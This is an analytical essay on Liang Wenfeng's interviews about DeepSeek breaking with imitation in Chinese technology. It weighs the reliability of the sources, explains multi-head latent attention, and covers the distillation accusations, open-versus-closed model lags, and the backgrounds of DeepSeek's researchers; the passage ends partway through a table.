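# Liang Wenfeng's account of DeepSeek as a break with imitation in Chinese technology

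## The two interviews and the argument against following

Liang Wenfeng is a Chinese engineer who made a fortune in quantitative trading, which uses algorithms to buy and sell shares. In 2023 he founded DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou that builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the intellectual work that people do. DeepSeek lets anyone download and use its models' weights, the parameters that training produces, which Liang calls open source. In two long interviews with the Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌), in May 2023 and July 2024, he explained why a hedge fund would pay for such a laboratory. In the second, he also argued that Chinese technology firms had lived off other people's inventions for thirty years and that somebody had to start inventing.

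Liang was born in 1985 and grew up near Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast, the son of a primary school teacher. Fortune (2025) reports that he entered Zhejiang University at 17 and earned a master's degree in information and communication engineering in 2010. He started an investment firm with classmates in 2013 and co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer (幻方) in 2015, according to a profile from The Economist that the Taiwanese site cnyes reprinted in *DeepSeek創始人梁文鋒的故事*. By 2021 High-Flyer managed 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion. It also owned about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, chips used to train large models, and only four other Chinese companies had as many at the time.

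Waves belongs to the technology media company 36Kr. Yu Lili wrote both pieces and Liu Jing edited them. Yu's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) came out on 23 May, the same month that High-Flyer named its AI venture DeepSeek. It examines what a trading fund wanted in a field that the internet giants had just entered.

The second interview, of 17 July 2024, followed a price war that began in May, when DeepSeek released a model called V2 and charged 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, per million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). Waves put that at a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, cut a price five days later, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said the price war surprised him. He said V2 sold for slightly more than it cost to run, whereas the large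 companies had higher costs and were selling at a loss, as internet firms used to do to win users. The interview moved from prices to invention because DeepSeek's researchers had lowered its costs by changing the model's architecture, the design of its internal computation.

### How far the texts can be trusted

Both interviews are edited, and Waves had its own thesis. The introduction to the 2024 Chinese text (暗涌) sets out the common view that Americans take technology from zero to one and the Chinese take it from one to ten, and presents Liang as the exception. Several questions then invite him to compare the two countries. Some of the emphasis on China therefore comes from the interviewer, though the strongest statements are Liang's.

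Most foreign readers know the 2024 interview through translations, which vary. In *Deepseek*, an annotated translation from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Liang correctly compares the best Chinese models with the best foreign ones and estimates that the Chinese models needed more computing power for the same result. Cosmia Nebula, who translated both interviews, makes the comparison with "the best domestic or foreign level", which omits the point about China.

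The word "copying" matters more, because ChinaTalk's introduction promises an account of why Chinese firms "settle for copying", which can mislead readers into thinking that Liang attacked a copying culture. In the Chinese text, the English word "copy" occurs twice, both times in the interviewer's questions. Liang's own words are following (跟随, or the English "follow"), imitation (模仿), freeriding (搭便车) and 拿来主义, literally "take-ism", which the writer Lu Xun coined for helping oneself to whatever is useful. ChinaTalk translates 拿来主义 as "indiscriminate borrowing", but nothing in Liang's sentence corresponds to "indiscriminate". He does use an ordinary Chinese word for copying (复制) once, about Nvidia's chips, which he says are easy to copy in theory. He isn't accusing anyone of theft. By following, he means building on technology that others originated and earning money from its applications,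 which is legal and often sensible.

A third text needs more caution. On 20 May 2026 Liang spoke to investors online for about four hours, and on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026), a transcript leaked. DeepSeek has not authenticated it. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified it either. They also reported that DeepSeek suspended a second round of fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated at the viral posts, though either a genuine leak or a damaging fake could have frustrated him.

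Reports published before the leak are better evidence. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported on 22 May that Liang had told investors open-source AGI research would come ahead of commercialisation. In June, Liu's *DeepSeek Financing Story* (2026) described the four-hour meeting and quoted Liang calling his team very ordinary people without fame. (The byline is Liu Jing, which is also the name of the editor of the Waves interviews.) The leaked text has nearly the same sentence. A forger could have copied it from Liu, but the meeting almost certainly took place and the gist is probably right.

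The transcript's wording is less reliable. Tencent Tech's collated Chinese version sorts Liang's remarks by topic, so their original order is lost. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, gives all 118 remarks in English and suspects a transcription error in one where Liang seems to defend "not open-sourcing", which contradicts everything else he says on the subject. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) has the same technical term as both "MILES" and "MIS" in one exchange. The transcript is decent evidence of Liang's views where several remarks agree, but a poor guide to his exact words.

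### From curiosity to China

The 2023 interview contains almost nothing about China's place in technology. When asked why a fund would do open-ended research, Liang said the reason was curiosity. He wanted to test conjectures, such as the idea that human thinking may be a process of language, in which case a language model might develop into AGI. In the nearer term, he planned to replicate GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, while investigating what was not yet understood about it.

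Liang already distinguished replication from research, but as a matter of budgeting. A team could replicate a model using published papers and open-source code, with a few training runs or by adjusting an existing model. Research required many experiments and comparisons, and therefore more chips and better people. The only imitators mentioned in the conversation are rival funds that had tried to copy High-Flyer's direct sales. Liang also said that innovation is expensive and sometimes wasteful, so it can happen only when an economy has developed far enough, a remark that points towards his later argument.

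By July 2024, DeepSeek had gone from planning a replica to publishing its own architecture. Liang's national argument against following appears on the record only alongside that result. He may well have had it in mind earlier, but as recorded it is partly an interpretation of a success he had already had.

Put in order, the argument of 2024 has four steps:

1. For some thirty years Chinese firms took technology that others had created and made money from applications of it.
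2. They did this out of habit and lack of confidence. Capital was no longer what they lacked.
3. People speak of Chinese AI as a year or two behind American AI, but the real gap is between originality and imitation.
4. Some Chinese firm must therefore work at the frontier and share what it finds. Once enough such firms succeed, attitudes will change.

### Thirty years of other people's technology

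Liang said the Chinese had grown used to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as something that dropped from the sky. They could lie at home for eighteen months and better hardware and software would come out. He said they were now treating the scaling law, the observation that language models improve predictably with more computing power and data, in the same way. According to Liang, generations of people in a technical community led by the West had worked to bring such progress about, and the Chinese had overlooked that work because they had not taken part in it.

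As history, this claim is too sweeping unless it is read with Liang's own qualifications. He was speaking of information technology, and he said that China had "basically" (基本) not taken part. Even with those limits, Huawei's contribution to the 5G telephone standards is hard to reconcile with the claim. The exceptions outside computing are larger, and Liang had a personal connection to one of them. According to the 2023 interview, a friend who once tried to recruit him to build flying machines in Shenzhen went on to found DJI, the drone maker. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, predicted after V2 that Chinese models would matter just as Chinese drones and electric cars did.

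Much here depends on what counts as innovation. Reuters's January 2025 profile, which Fidelity carried as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, listed electric vehicles among the foreign inventions that China had scaled up faster than the countries they came from. Someone who counts cheaper and better manufacturing as invention will find a good deal of it in China before DeepSeek. Liang used a narrower standard, by which innovation means new technology that other people at the frontier adopt.

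### Habit, money and the case for following

Liang attributed the pattern to inertia (惯性). He ruled out a shortage of capital, since the profits of ByteDance and Tencent were not low by world standards. He said firms lacked confidence and did not know how to organise very able people to produce something new. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, everyone from investors to the large companies thought the gap was too wide and chose to focus on applications.

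Waves had printed the economic argument for following in its own introduction. A new generation of models would come out within months anyway, so a Chinese company did better to wait, follow and make good applications than to pay for repeated failed experiments. That argument is hard to dispute for a poor country, and Liang did not really dispute it. He granted that the habit of borrowing had to do with China's earlier national conditions, which is consistent with his 2023 remark about developed economies. He also called it reasonable for a firm that only wants products to adopt the architecture of Llama, Meta's open model. So he was claiming less than the rhetoric suggests. He accepted that following had once made sense, but thought the reason for it no longer applied.

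Lack of nerve may not be why companies avoided frontier research. A company that had calculated it would lose would behave the same way, and ByteDance's profits are consistent with either explanation. When Waves asked about fundraising, Liang himself named a material obstacle, the embargo on advanced chips, and said money had never been the problem.

The interviewer also brought up Zhu Xiaohu of GSR Ventures, a venture capitalist whom Waves counted among the believers in the market. Liang answered that Zhu was consistent, but that his approach suited companies seeking quick money, and that the most profitable American companies were all high-technology firms that had accumulated knowledge for a long time before profiting from it. Liang was still judging companies by profit, only over a longer period. He also considered only successful companies, though plenty of firms accumulate technology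 for years and then fail. Zhu's view is still fairly sound as advice to a single company. Liang seems to have been more candid in 2023, when he said that he probably could not find a commercial reason for what DeepSeek was doing.

### Originality, imitation and the view from other laboratories

Liang argued that even hard work could not close a lag of a year or two while only one side originated technology, because the leader would have moved on each time the follower caught up. His example was Nvidia, whose lead he credited to a whole Western community of researchers and companies who could see the next generation of technology coming and had a roadmap for it. Many Chinese chips had failed to develop, he said, because their makers had no such community and worked from second-hand information. This is the most persuasive part of the interview because it explains how the lag persists. People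 who do frontier work learn what is coming before anyone publishes it. Liang was modest about V2 itself, saying that it was a very ordinary innovation by American standards and caused surprise because a Chinese company had made it.

Eighteen months later, several of his competitors said something similar at AGI-Next, a meeting that Zhipu and Tsinghua University held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the discussion. The moderator asked what would turn Chinese teams from followers into leaders, and nobody on the panel objected to the word "followers".

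Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, came closest to Liang's view. He said Chinese teams very quickly replicate what others discover, and often do better in particular respects, but whether they can lead a new paradigm "may be the core issue". His example was pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Pretraining is difficult, but others had shown that it works, so Chinese researchers were confident of mastering it within months. Long-term memory, or learning that continues after training, drew fewer people because nobody knew whether it could be done. Yao also allowed that the difference might be a matter of timing, since OpenAI had begun on these things in 2022 and Chinese laboratories in 2023, and shared understanding takes time to build up.

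Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a different reason. He said that American computing power might be 10 to 100 times China's, and that American laboratories used much of theirs for next-generation research, while his team used most of its own to meet delivery requirements. He did mention that wealthy Americans take risks which wealthy Chinese avoid. He put the chance that the leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years at 20 per cent, and called that very optimistic. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap might still be widening, because the Americans kept most of their models closed and Chinese successes in open source made China's position look better than it was. Caixin Global's *AI industry at a turning point as chatbots hit their limits* (2026) also singled out that warning.

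These men run rival laboratories and had no reason to flatter DeepSeek, so their agreement that China replicates faster than it originates is some evidence that it does. But they also had an interest in saying so, since the moderator closed the panel with an appeal for more capital and computing power. They disagree about the cause, which leaves Liang's account in doubt. Yao's explanation is largely cultural, like Liang's, while Lin's is largely material. If Lin is right, confidence alone would not have changed much.

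### Why publish?

Liang needed a separate argument for why a Chinese firm at the frontier should give its results away. He said that a closed model gives only short-lived protection against a disruptive technology, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. DeepSeek therefore kept its value in its team, which gained know-how and a way of working that outsiders could not download. In his view, DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and giving its work away helped it attract engineers, because they take pride in seeing others follow their work. He called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one.

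Liang also had an industrial plan in which DeepSeek would make the base models and other companies would build products on them. In 2023 he already intended to share most training results, so that even a small app could use large models cheaply.

Liang's argument about secrecy is hard to reconcile with his argument against following. If secrets fail to protect a leader because followers are good at catching up, following looks like a sound strategy. His best answer comes elsewhere in the interview, where he says that technology has no secrets but that reproducing it takes time and money, and that this made Nvidia's position secure. A follower can then reach any given point and still be late for the next. But the same delay would protect a company that kept its methods closed, at least for a while, and that may be long enough for a business. Liang's plan for the industry would also leave most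 Chinese firms building applications on someone else's model, as before, though they would be following DeepSeek instead of Meta.

Liang illustrated the last step, that examples would change minds, with a memory from childhood. In Guangdong in the 1990s, when money was easy to make, parents used to come to his father's house convinced that schooling was useless. A generation later the easy money had gone and they thought the opposite. He expected opinion in Chinese business to change in the same way, once people saw that past fortunes had owed much to luck and society rewarded those who did hard technical work. He said this needed only "a bunch of facts and a process". When the interviewer objected that a weak economy and scarce capital might suppress innovation, he answered that China's industrial restructuring would depend on innovation more than before.

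### Readings after January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek's free assistant set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, and reporters looking for its founder mostly found the two interviews. Reuters stressed the contrast between DeepSeek and an industry used to taking inventions from abroad. It also quoted Liang as saying that a company that open-sources its work "will have soft power", which makes the remark sound as if it were about diplomacy. The Chinese phrase (文化的吸引力) means "cultural attraction", and the passage is about what engineers find rewarding.

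The Economist, in the Chinese version on cnyes, drew a lesson for Beijing from the contrast between originality and imitation. It said the state had spent heavily trying to build a technical community like Nvidia's and had failed. That may be true, but Liang says nothing about state spending in the interview. The left-wing MR Online introduced its own translation with talk of an "Eastern-led revolution", which fits oddly with Liang's statement that he wanted to join a game Americans were already playing.

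Sun (2025), a media scholar in Sydney, thought foreign commentators had missed Liang's main target. She read him as challenging his peers in China to throw away their playbooks or make room for younger people. The text supports her, since nearly every criticism in it is aimed at Chinese companies and investors. However, she dates both interviews to 2023, which obscures the change between them.

In China Liang quickly became a public figure, and state television showed him at a government symposium among officials and the heads of state-owned companies. By August 2026 ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* judged from the leaked transcript that he had somewhat settled into the role of national champion, though not eagerly. The change of attitude he had predicted is easiest to see among investors, whom he had listed in 2024 among those who lacked confidence. Liu counted about a hundred institutions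 and individuals behind DeepSeek's first outside funding in 2026, and one investor was keeping every document in the hope of framing them. But they were backing a laboratory whose results were already known worldwide, while Liang had found people lacking confidence in work that nobody had yet shown to be possible.

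## How original DeepSeek's models are

By Liang's standard, a Chinese company innovates when others at the frontier adopt its new technology. Whether DeepSeek has done so depends partly on what counts as copying. A laboratory can reuse a published architecture, work out how to get a result that a rival has shown to be possible, or improve a method that the whole field shares. It can also train its model on the outputs of another model, which is called distillation. DeepSeek openly distils its own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic accuse it of distilling theirs as well.

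### A first model built like Llama

DeepSeek's first general-purpose language model came close to the kind of imitation Liang later criticised. Its researchers wrote in a January 2024 paper that the detailed design largely followed Meta's Llama, and Analytics India Magazine called the architecture "akin to LLaMA". According to the model card, DeepSeek trained the 67-billion-parameter version from scratch on 2 trillion tokens rather than starting from Meta's trained weights.

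The team also did some research of its own. It ran experiments at eight levels of computing power, with ten combinations of model size and data at each, and fitted formulas to the results. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey since updated, reports that the best model size grows with the 0.52 power of the computing budget and the best amount of data with the 0.48 power. Ten times the computing power calls for a model about 3.3 times as large and about 3 times as much data. OpenAI had published a study of this kind in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, so the method was familiar, but a team that only wanted a product could have skipped the experiments.

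Llama itself tracks the order of tokens with a Chinese technique, rotary position embeddings, which Su Jianlin and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen published in 2021. Liang overlooked this work when he said that China had basically taken no part in real innovation.

### How MLA saves memory

In ChinaTalk's translation of the 2024 interview, Liang estimated that Llama's design was two generations behind the best foreign work in training efficiency and running costs. DeepSeek-V2, released that May, replaced Llama's attention mechanism with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which began as a young researcher's idea.

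Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. For every token, each layer of the model computes keys, which determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and values, which carry the information it contributes. Each layer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel. To avoid recomputing all the keys and values at every step, the server keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which lists Liang as an author, explains that fetching them then becomes the main limit on speed, rather than the calculation itself.

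Google researchers had already found ways to shrink the cache. In grouped-query attention, which they published in 2023, several heads share one set of keys and values. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model used it, as did the larger Llama models. Sharing saves memory but tends to cost some accuracy. MLA keeps separate keys and values for every head and compresses what the server stores:

1. The model multiplies a token's internal representation by a matrix that reduces it from 5,120 numbers to a vector, c, of 512.
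2. The server stores c in place of the keys and values.
3. Two more matrices can expand c into a key, Kc, and a value, Vc, for each head. Training adjusts these matrices together with the compressing one, so that c retains what the heads need.
4. In practice the server can skip the expansion. Attention multiplies a query, q, from the new token by each old key, and q · (Kc) equals (Kᵀq) · c. The server therefore transforms the query once and compares it directly with every stored c. A similar rearrangement works for the values.
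5. Rotary position embeddings would spoil this shortcut, because they rotate each key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the rotation would come between q and K. MLA leaves position out of c and stores it in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share.

V2 has 128 heads in each layer, and each key or value for a head has 128 numbers. For one token, the alternatives compare as follows:

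| Type of attention | Numbers stored in each layer |
|---|---|
| Standard, 128 heads | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 |
| Grouped-query, 8 shared sets | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 |
| MLA | 512 + 64 = 576 |

MLA thus stores 1.8 per cent of what standard attention with the same heads would need, a reduction of about 57 times. McCormick (2025) gives about 28 times, which counts only the keys or only the values. He also notes that MLA needs roughly four times as many arithmetic operations, which is apparently worthwhile when memory is the bottleneck.

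Waves reported a smaller reduction, to between 5 and 13 per cent. It didn't explain the range, but the V2 paper contains a similar one. DeepSeek's researchers trained two pairs of models, each with one model using standard attention and the other using MLA. The MLA cache was 14 per cent of the size of the standard one in the smaller pair and 4 per cent in the larger. Those percentages correspond to standard models with 16 and 56 heads, so MLA had less to save than with 128.

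The paper's best-known figure is a 93.3 per cent cut in the cache, to 6.7 per cent of what the 67-billion-parameter model needed. Bouchard (2025), in *How FlashMLA Cuts KV Cache Memory to 6.7%*, attributes the cut to FlashMLA, DeepSeek's software for running MLA. But MLA can account for only part of it. The older model stored 2,048 numbers per token in each of 95 layers, or 194,560 in total, while V2 stores 576 in each of 60 layers, or 34,560, which is 17.8 per cent as many. The rest of the cut seems to come from rounding, since DeepSeek stored each number in about 6 bits when it put V2 into service. If the older model used the usual 16 bits, this reduces the 17.8 per cent to 6.7 per cent.

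V2 generated text up to 5.76 times as fast as the older model. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* attributes this to MLA, but V2 also used fewer parameters per token and less precise numbers, so MLA may not account for all of the speedup.

The comparison with other companies' models is more useful. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, V2's successor, caches 70 kilobytes per token, against 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention. V3's cache is about five to seven times smaller, partly because V3 has fewer layers.

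Waves quoted an AI researcher who said that hardly anyone had successfully modified attention since its invention. This gave DeepSeek too much credit, because large models already used grouped-query attention. In *The Ultimate Tug-of-War between Cache and Performance*, published within days of V2's release, Su (2024) called MLA an improvement on grouped-query attention. Su had also developed the position embeddings that DeepSeek had to work around.

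MLA stood out from other ways of saving memory because it did not seem to reduce a model's quality. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that in the V2 paper's tests grouped-query attention did worse than standard attention, while MLA could do slightly better. DeepSeek tested the two methods on different models, though, so the comparison between them is indirect. Raschka's colleagues also tell him that grouped-query attention works better, or is at least easier to tune, in models with fewer than about 100 billion parameters.

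V2's other main efficiency gain came from mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and Google had applied it to large language models years before DeepSeek. DeepSeek's version divides the model into many small experts and adds a few that process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues put the computation needed to train it at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a conventional 72-billion-parameter model and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. They describe the reduction as an order of magnitude, which is true only of the comparison with Llama.

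### Who adopted the designs

Other laboratories soon copied MLA, as Chinese companies used to copy Llama. Raschka's list of models that use it includes Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Ling 2.5 from China, Mistral Large 3 from France, and Sarvam 105B from India. Kimi K2 uses DeepSeek's whole design at a larger size. Sarvam's case is the most informative, because the company used grouped-query attention in its 30-billion-parameter model and switched to MLA for the larger one. It presumably chose MLA on its merits, at a scale where Raschka's colleagues would expect it to work.

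There is less evidence from American companies. *LIMINAL* (2025) describes Meta's Llama 4 as using mixture of experts, but Meta could have taken that technique from Google's work. The leading American laboratories don't publish the architectures of their closed models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use MLA. DeepSeek therefore meets Liang's standard among developers of open models, but its influence on the most capable models is unknown.

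Moonshot still uses MLA in some layers of Kimi K3, for which *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) presents a further way to compress the cache. DeepSeek itself has replaced MLA in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with two designs that merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. One merges a few tokens at a time and uses only the most relevant merged entries, while the other merges many more at a time and uses all the merged entries. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs a tenth of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2.

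V4 also shows how much DeepSeek still takes from others. It uses Muon, a training algorithm that the American researcher Keller Jordan devised and Moonshot adapted for large models. It also builds on ByteDance's Hyper-Connections, which widen the path carrying information between layers into several parallel streams. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. To prevent this, it required the matrices that mix the streams to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1. Such matrices can't amplify the signal, however many layers it passes through.

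Moonshot took MLA from DeepSeek, and DeepSeek took a training method partly from Moonshot. This exchange looks much like the technical community whose absence Liang regretted in 2024. It also makes it harder to separate originality strictly from imitation, since V4 contains plenty of both.

### Reproducing OpenAI's reasoning model

R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, built on a discovery by OpenAI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and showed that a model could solve harder problems if it learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish its training method and hid o1's full reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, and published R1's training method and weights.

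DeepSeek's researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their algorithm, from an earlier DeepSeek paper on mathematics, has the model answer a question several times. It then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, so it doesn't need a second large model to estimate how good each answer should be. In one experiment, the researchers applied the algorithm to V3's base model without first showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

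R1 fits Yao Shunyu's remark at AGI-Next about how quickly Chinese teams replicate. OpenAI had removed the largest uncertainty by showing that the approach worked. But DeepSeek still had to find a working method, which it then shared, so R1 was original in how it reached a goal taken from OpenAI.

### The distillation charges

In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, and that it suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to build competing models. The company did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge how much data was involved or which DeepSeek model, if any, had used it.

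DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper after peer review. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that V3's base model had learned from web pages, some containing answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not deliberately added any. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, found the denial plausible because other laboratories had since got good results from reinforcement learning alone. It is also more plausible because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so nobody could simply collect it. DeepSeek could still have benefited from ordinary answers by OpenAI's models at some other stage.

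In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges in total. It attributed only about 150,000 of these, less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, though reports often repeat the total as if it described DeepSeek alone. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek wanted examples of reasoning, grades for answers that could serve as rewards in training, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions.

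A small share of the total could still be useful. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the later training of R1, so 150,000 good ones would add substantially to a set like that. They would be negligible beside the 33 trillion tokens used in the initial training of the larger V4 model. Distillation might therefore explain some of how well a model answers, but it can't explain MLA, because a model's answers don't reveal a new architecture. DeepSeek's statement to Nature concerned OpenAI and came five months before Anthropic's charge, so it doesn't answer Anthropic.

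American companies also train on DeepSeek's outputs. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, give Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example. DeepSeek's licence allows this, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms don't. If the charges are true, DeepSeek broke its competitors' rules, and its results owe more to their models than it has admitted.

### How large the gap is now

In 2024 Liang dismissed the usual estimate that China was one or two years behind the United States. Most current estimates compare open models with closed ones. This is a fair substitute for comparing the countries because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo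 was 177. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

These figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not.

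DeepSeek has narrowed its gap with closed models since V3. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3 9.8 months behind the first closed model with the same score and the larger V4 model 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap it records. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag of three to six months in reasoning.

DeepSeek's newest model is V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September 2026. DeepSeek's release list says it was updated on 17 October. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claims that the model beat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on several tests, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some. But by December, the leading open model was Moonshot's. DeepSeek is one of several strong Chinese laboratories, and no longer the obvious exception Waves described.

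A lag in months can't show whether the real gap is originality, because a very fast imitator and an inventive laboratory with too few chips could both be 93 days behind. The shrinking lag also doesn't refute Liang's claim that China will always be a follower if it only imitates, since a follower can come very close without ever taking the lead.

### Originality or computing power

In 2024, Liang estimated that the best Chinese teams needed twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because their architectures and training methods were weaker. He thought that learning less from the same data doubled the requirement again, to four times. This was a gap in knowledge, separate from the number of chips a company owned. When he told Waves that chip bans were the problem, he was describing a second handicap, which hurts a laboratory more if it uses computing power inefficiently.

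In the May 2026 transcript, Liang attributes all the differences between Chinese and American models to computing power and sees almost no gap in talent. If the wording is right, he had dropped half of his earlier diagnosis. The simplest defence is that DeepSeek had since closed the efficiency gap, leaving only the gap in chips. MLA, mixture of experts and V4's smaller cache make that believable. But outsiders cannot confirm it, because those savings are measured against DeepSeek's older models or other open ones, and American laboratories keep the efficiency of their best models secret.

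The two statements also conflict less than they appear to, since in 2024 Liang had blamed companies, not the ability of Chinese researchers. Research requires chips, as he had said in 2023, so a shortage of computing power can lead to a lack of originality. Lin Junyang gave this explanation at AGI-Next, and by 2026 Liang seems to have largely accepted it.

His audience was also different. In 2024 he had no plans to raise money and was explaining why Chinese companies should be bolder. In 2026 he was talking to investors, who can pay for chips but can do little about a national lack of confidence. That is a reason to discount the word "all", though the chip shortage is real.

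Liang still expects to need a discovery, which is a harder problem for the later explanation. ChinaTalk's commentary on the transcript reports that he regards continual learning as the way to AGI and admits that his team doesn't yet know how to achieve it. More chips would let DeepSeek try more ideas, but somebody would still have to think of the right one. ChinaTalk also reads him as expecting America to keep its lead in capability for now while China drives down the price of AI, as it did with manufactured goods. That is close to the division of labour he objected to in 2024, except that Chinese companies would now be using architectures they had largely designed themselves.

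## Young researchers trained in China

Liang's answer to the poor organisation of talent in Chinese companies rested on three claims: that experience matters little in research, that people educated in China are good enough for frontier research, and that they will invent things if managers mostly leave them alone. Each claim could be true without the others. A laboratory could, for instance, hire inexperienced Americans or put new Chinese graduates under strict managers.

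### Ability before experience

Liang formed his view of experience at his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In Yu's 2023 interview he said that a company with short-term goals is right to look for people who have already done the job, but that over a longer period basic ability, creativity and love of the work matter more. By that standard, he said, China had plenty of candidates. High-Flyer filled its core technical posts mainly with new graduates and people one or two years out of university. Liang said that an experienced person will tell you without thinking how to do something, while an inexperienced one has to keep working it out and ends up with a solution that fits the present situation.

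Liang's examples came from finance. The founders of nearly all the other leading Chinese quantitative funds had worked for American or European ones, but he and his core team had started with no quantitative trading experience. One of High-Flyer's two main salespeople had traded in German machinery and the other had written software for a brokerage. They had no success in their first year and began to get results in their second. These are a founder's stories about a successful firm, and selling a fund is not much like designing a language model. Liang himself said that High-Flyer did not avoid experienced people, and he would not call the hiring rule the secret of its success.

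Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that DeepSeek must have hired "inscrutable wizards". Liang replied in 2024 that there were no wizards, mostly just new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. Nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. He granted that the top 50 people in the field might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself. He also thought people underestimated China's best researchers because so little hard research went on there that they had no chance to show their ability.

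### How MLA came about

Liang described a very loose organisation in both interviews. In 2023 he said High-Flyer had no performance targets and no written corporate culture, because writing things down gets in the way of innovation. It chose people who shared its values, gave them something important to do and didn't interfere. In 2024 he called DeepSeek entirely bottom-up, though he added that it assigned resources from above once an idea showed promise. Nobody assigned roles in advance, people who ran into a problem found colleagues to discuss it with, and anyone could use the chips in the training cluster without approval. The meeting rooms in the middle of the office had doors on both sides, which staff said allowed chance encounters.

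In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang said that MLA began with a young researcher, whom he didn't name, who summarised the main ways in which attention mechanisms were evolving and then thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team, which spent months getting the idea to work.

Freedom may explain where the idea came from, but somebody had to decide that it deserved a team and months of work. An AI researcher told Waves that most companies would have stopped such a plan at that point. Industry insiders and DeepSeek researchers told Waves that Liang made accurate high-level judgements and knew the technical details better than front-line researchers. His judgement may therefore have mattered as much as the lack of hierarchy. We can't separate the two effects from one success, particularly when nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many other ideas it backed and dropped.

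A note in ChinaTalk's translation compares the young researcher with Alec Radford, whose early work led to OpenAI's GPT models. It argues that a sharp person in their twenties can advance algorithms without the doctorate and years in industry that progress in chipmaking requires. This supports Liang's view that researchers don't need long experience. Although China has many such people, it also means his approach to hiring is not specifically Chinese.

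### What the authors' records show

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) checked the careers of the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers, from its first language model to R1. The data came from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, which had profiles for 211 of them and past affiliations for 201. Zegart and Johnston's June 2026 update (Hoover Institution, 2026) added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

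| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

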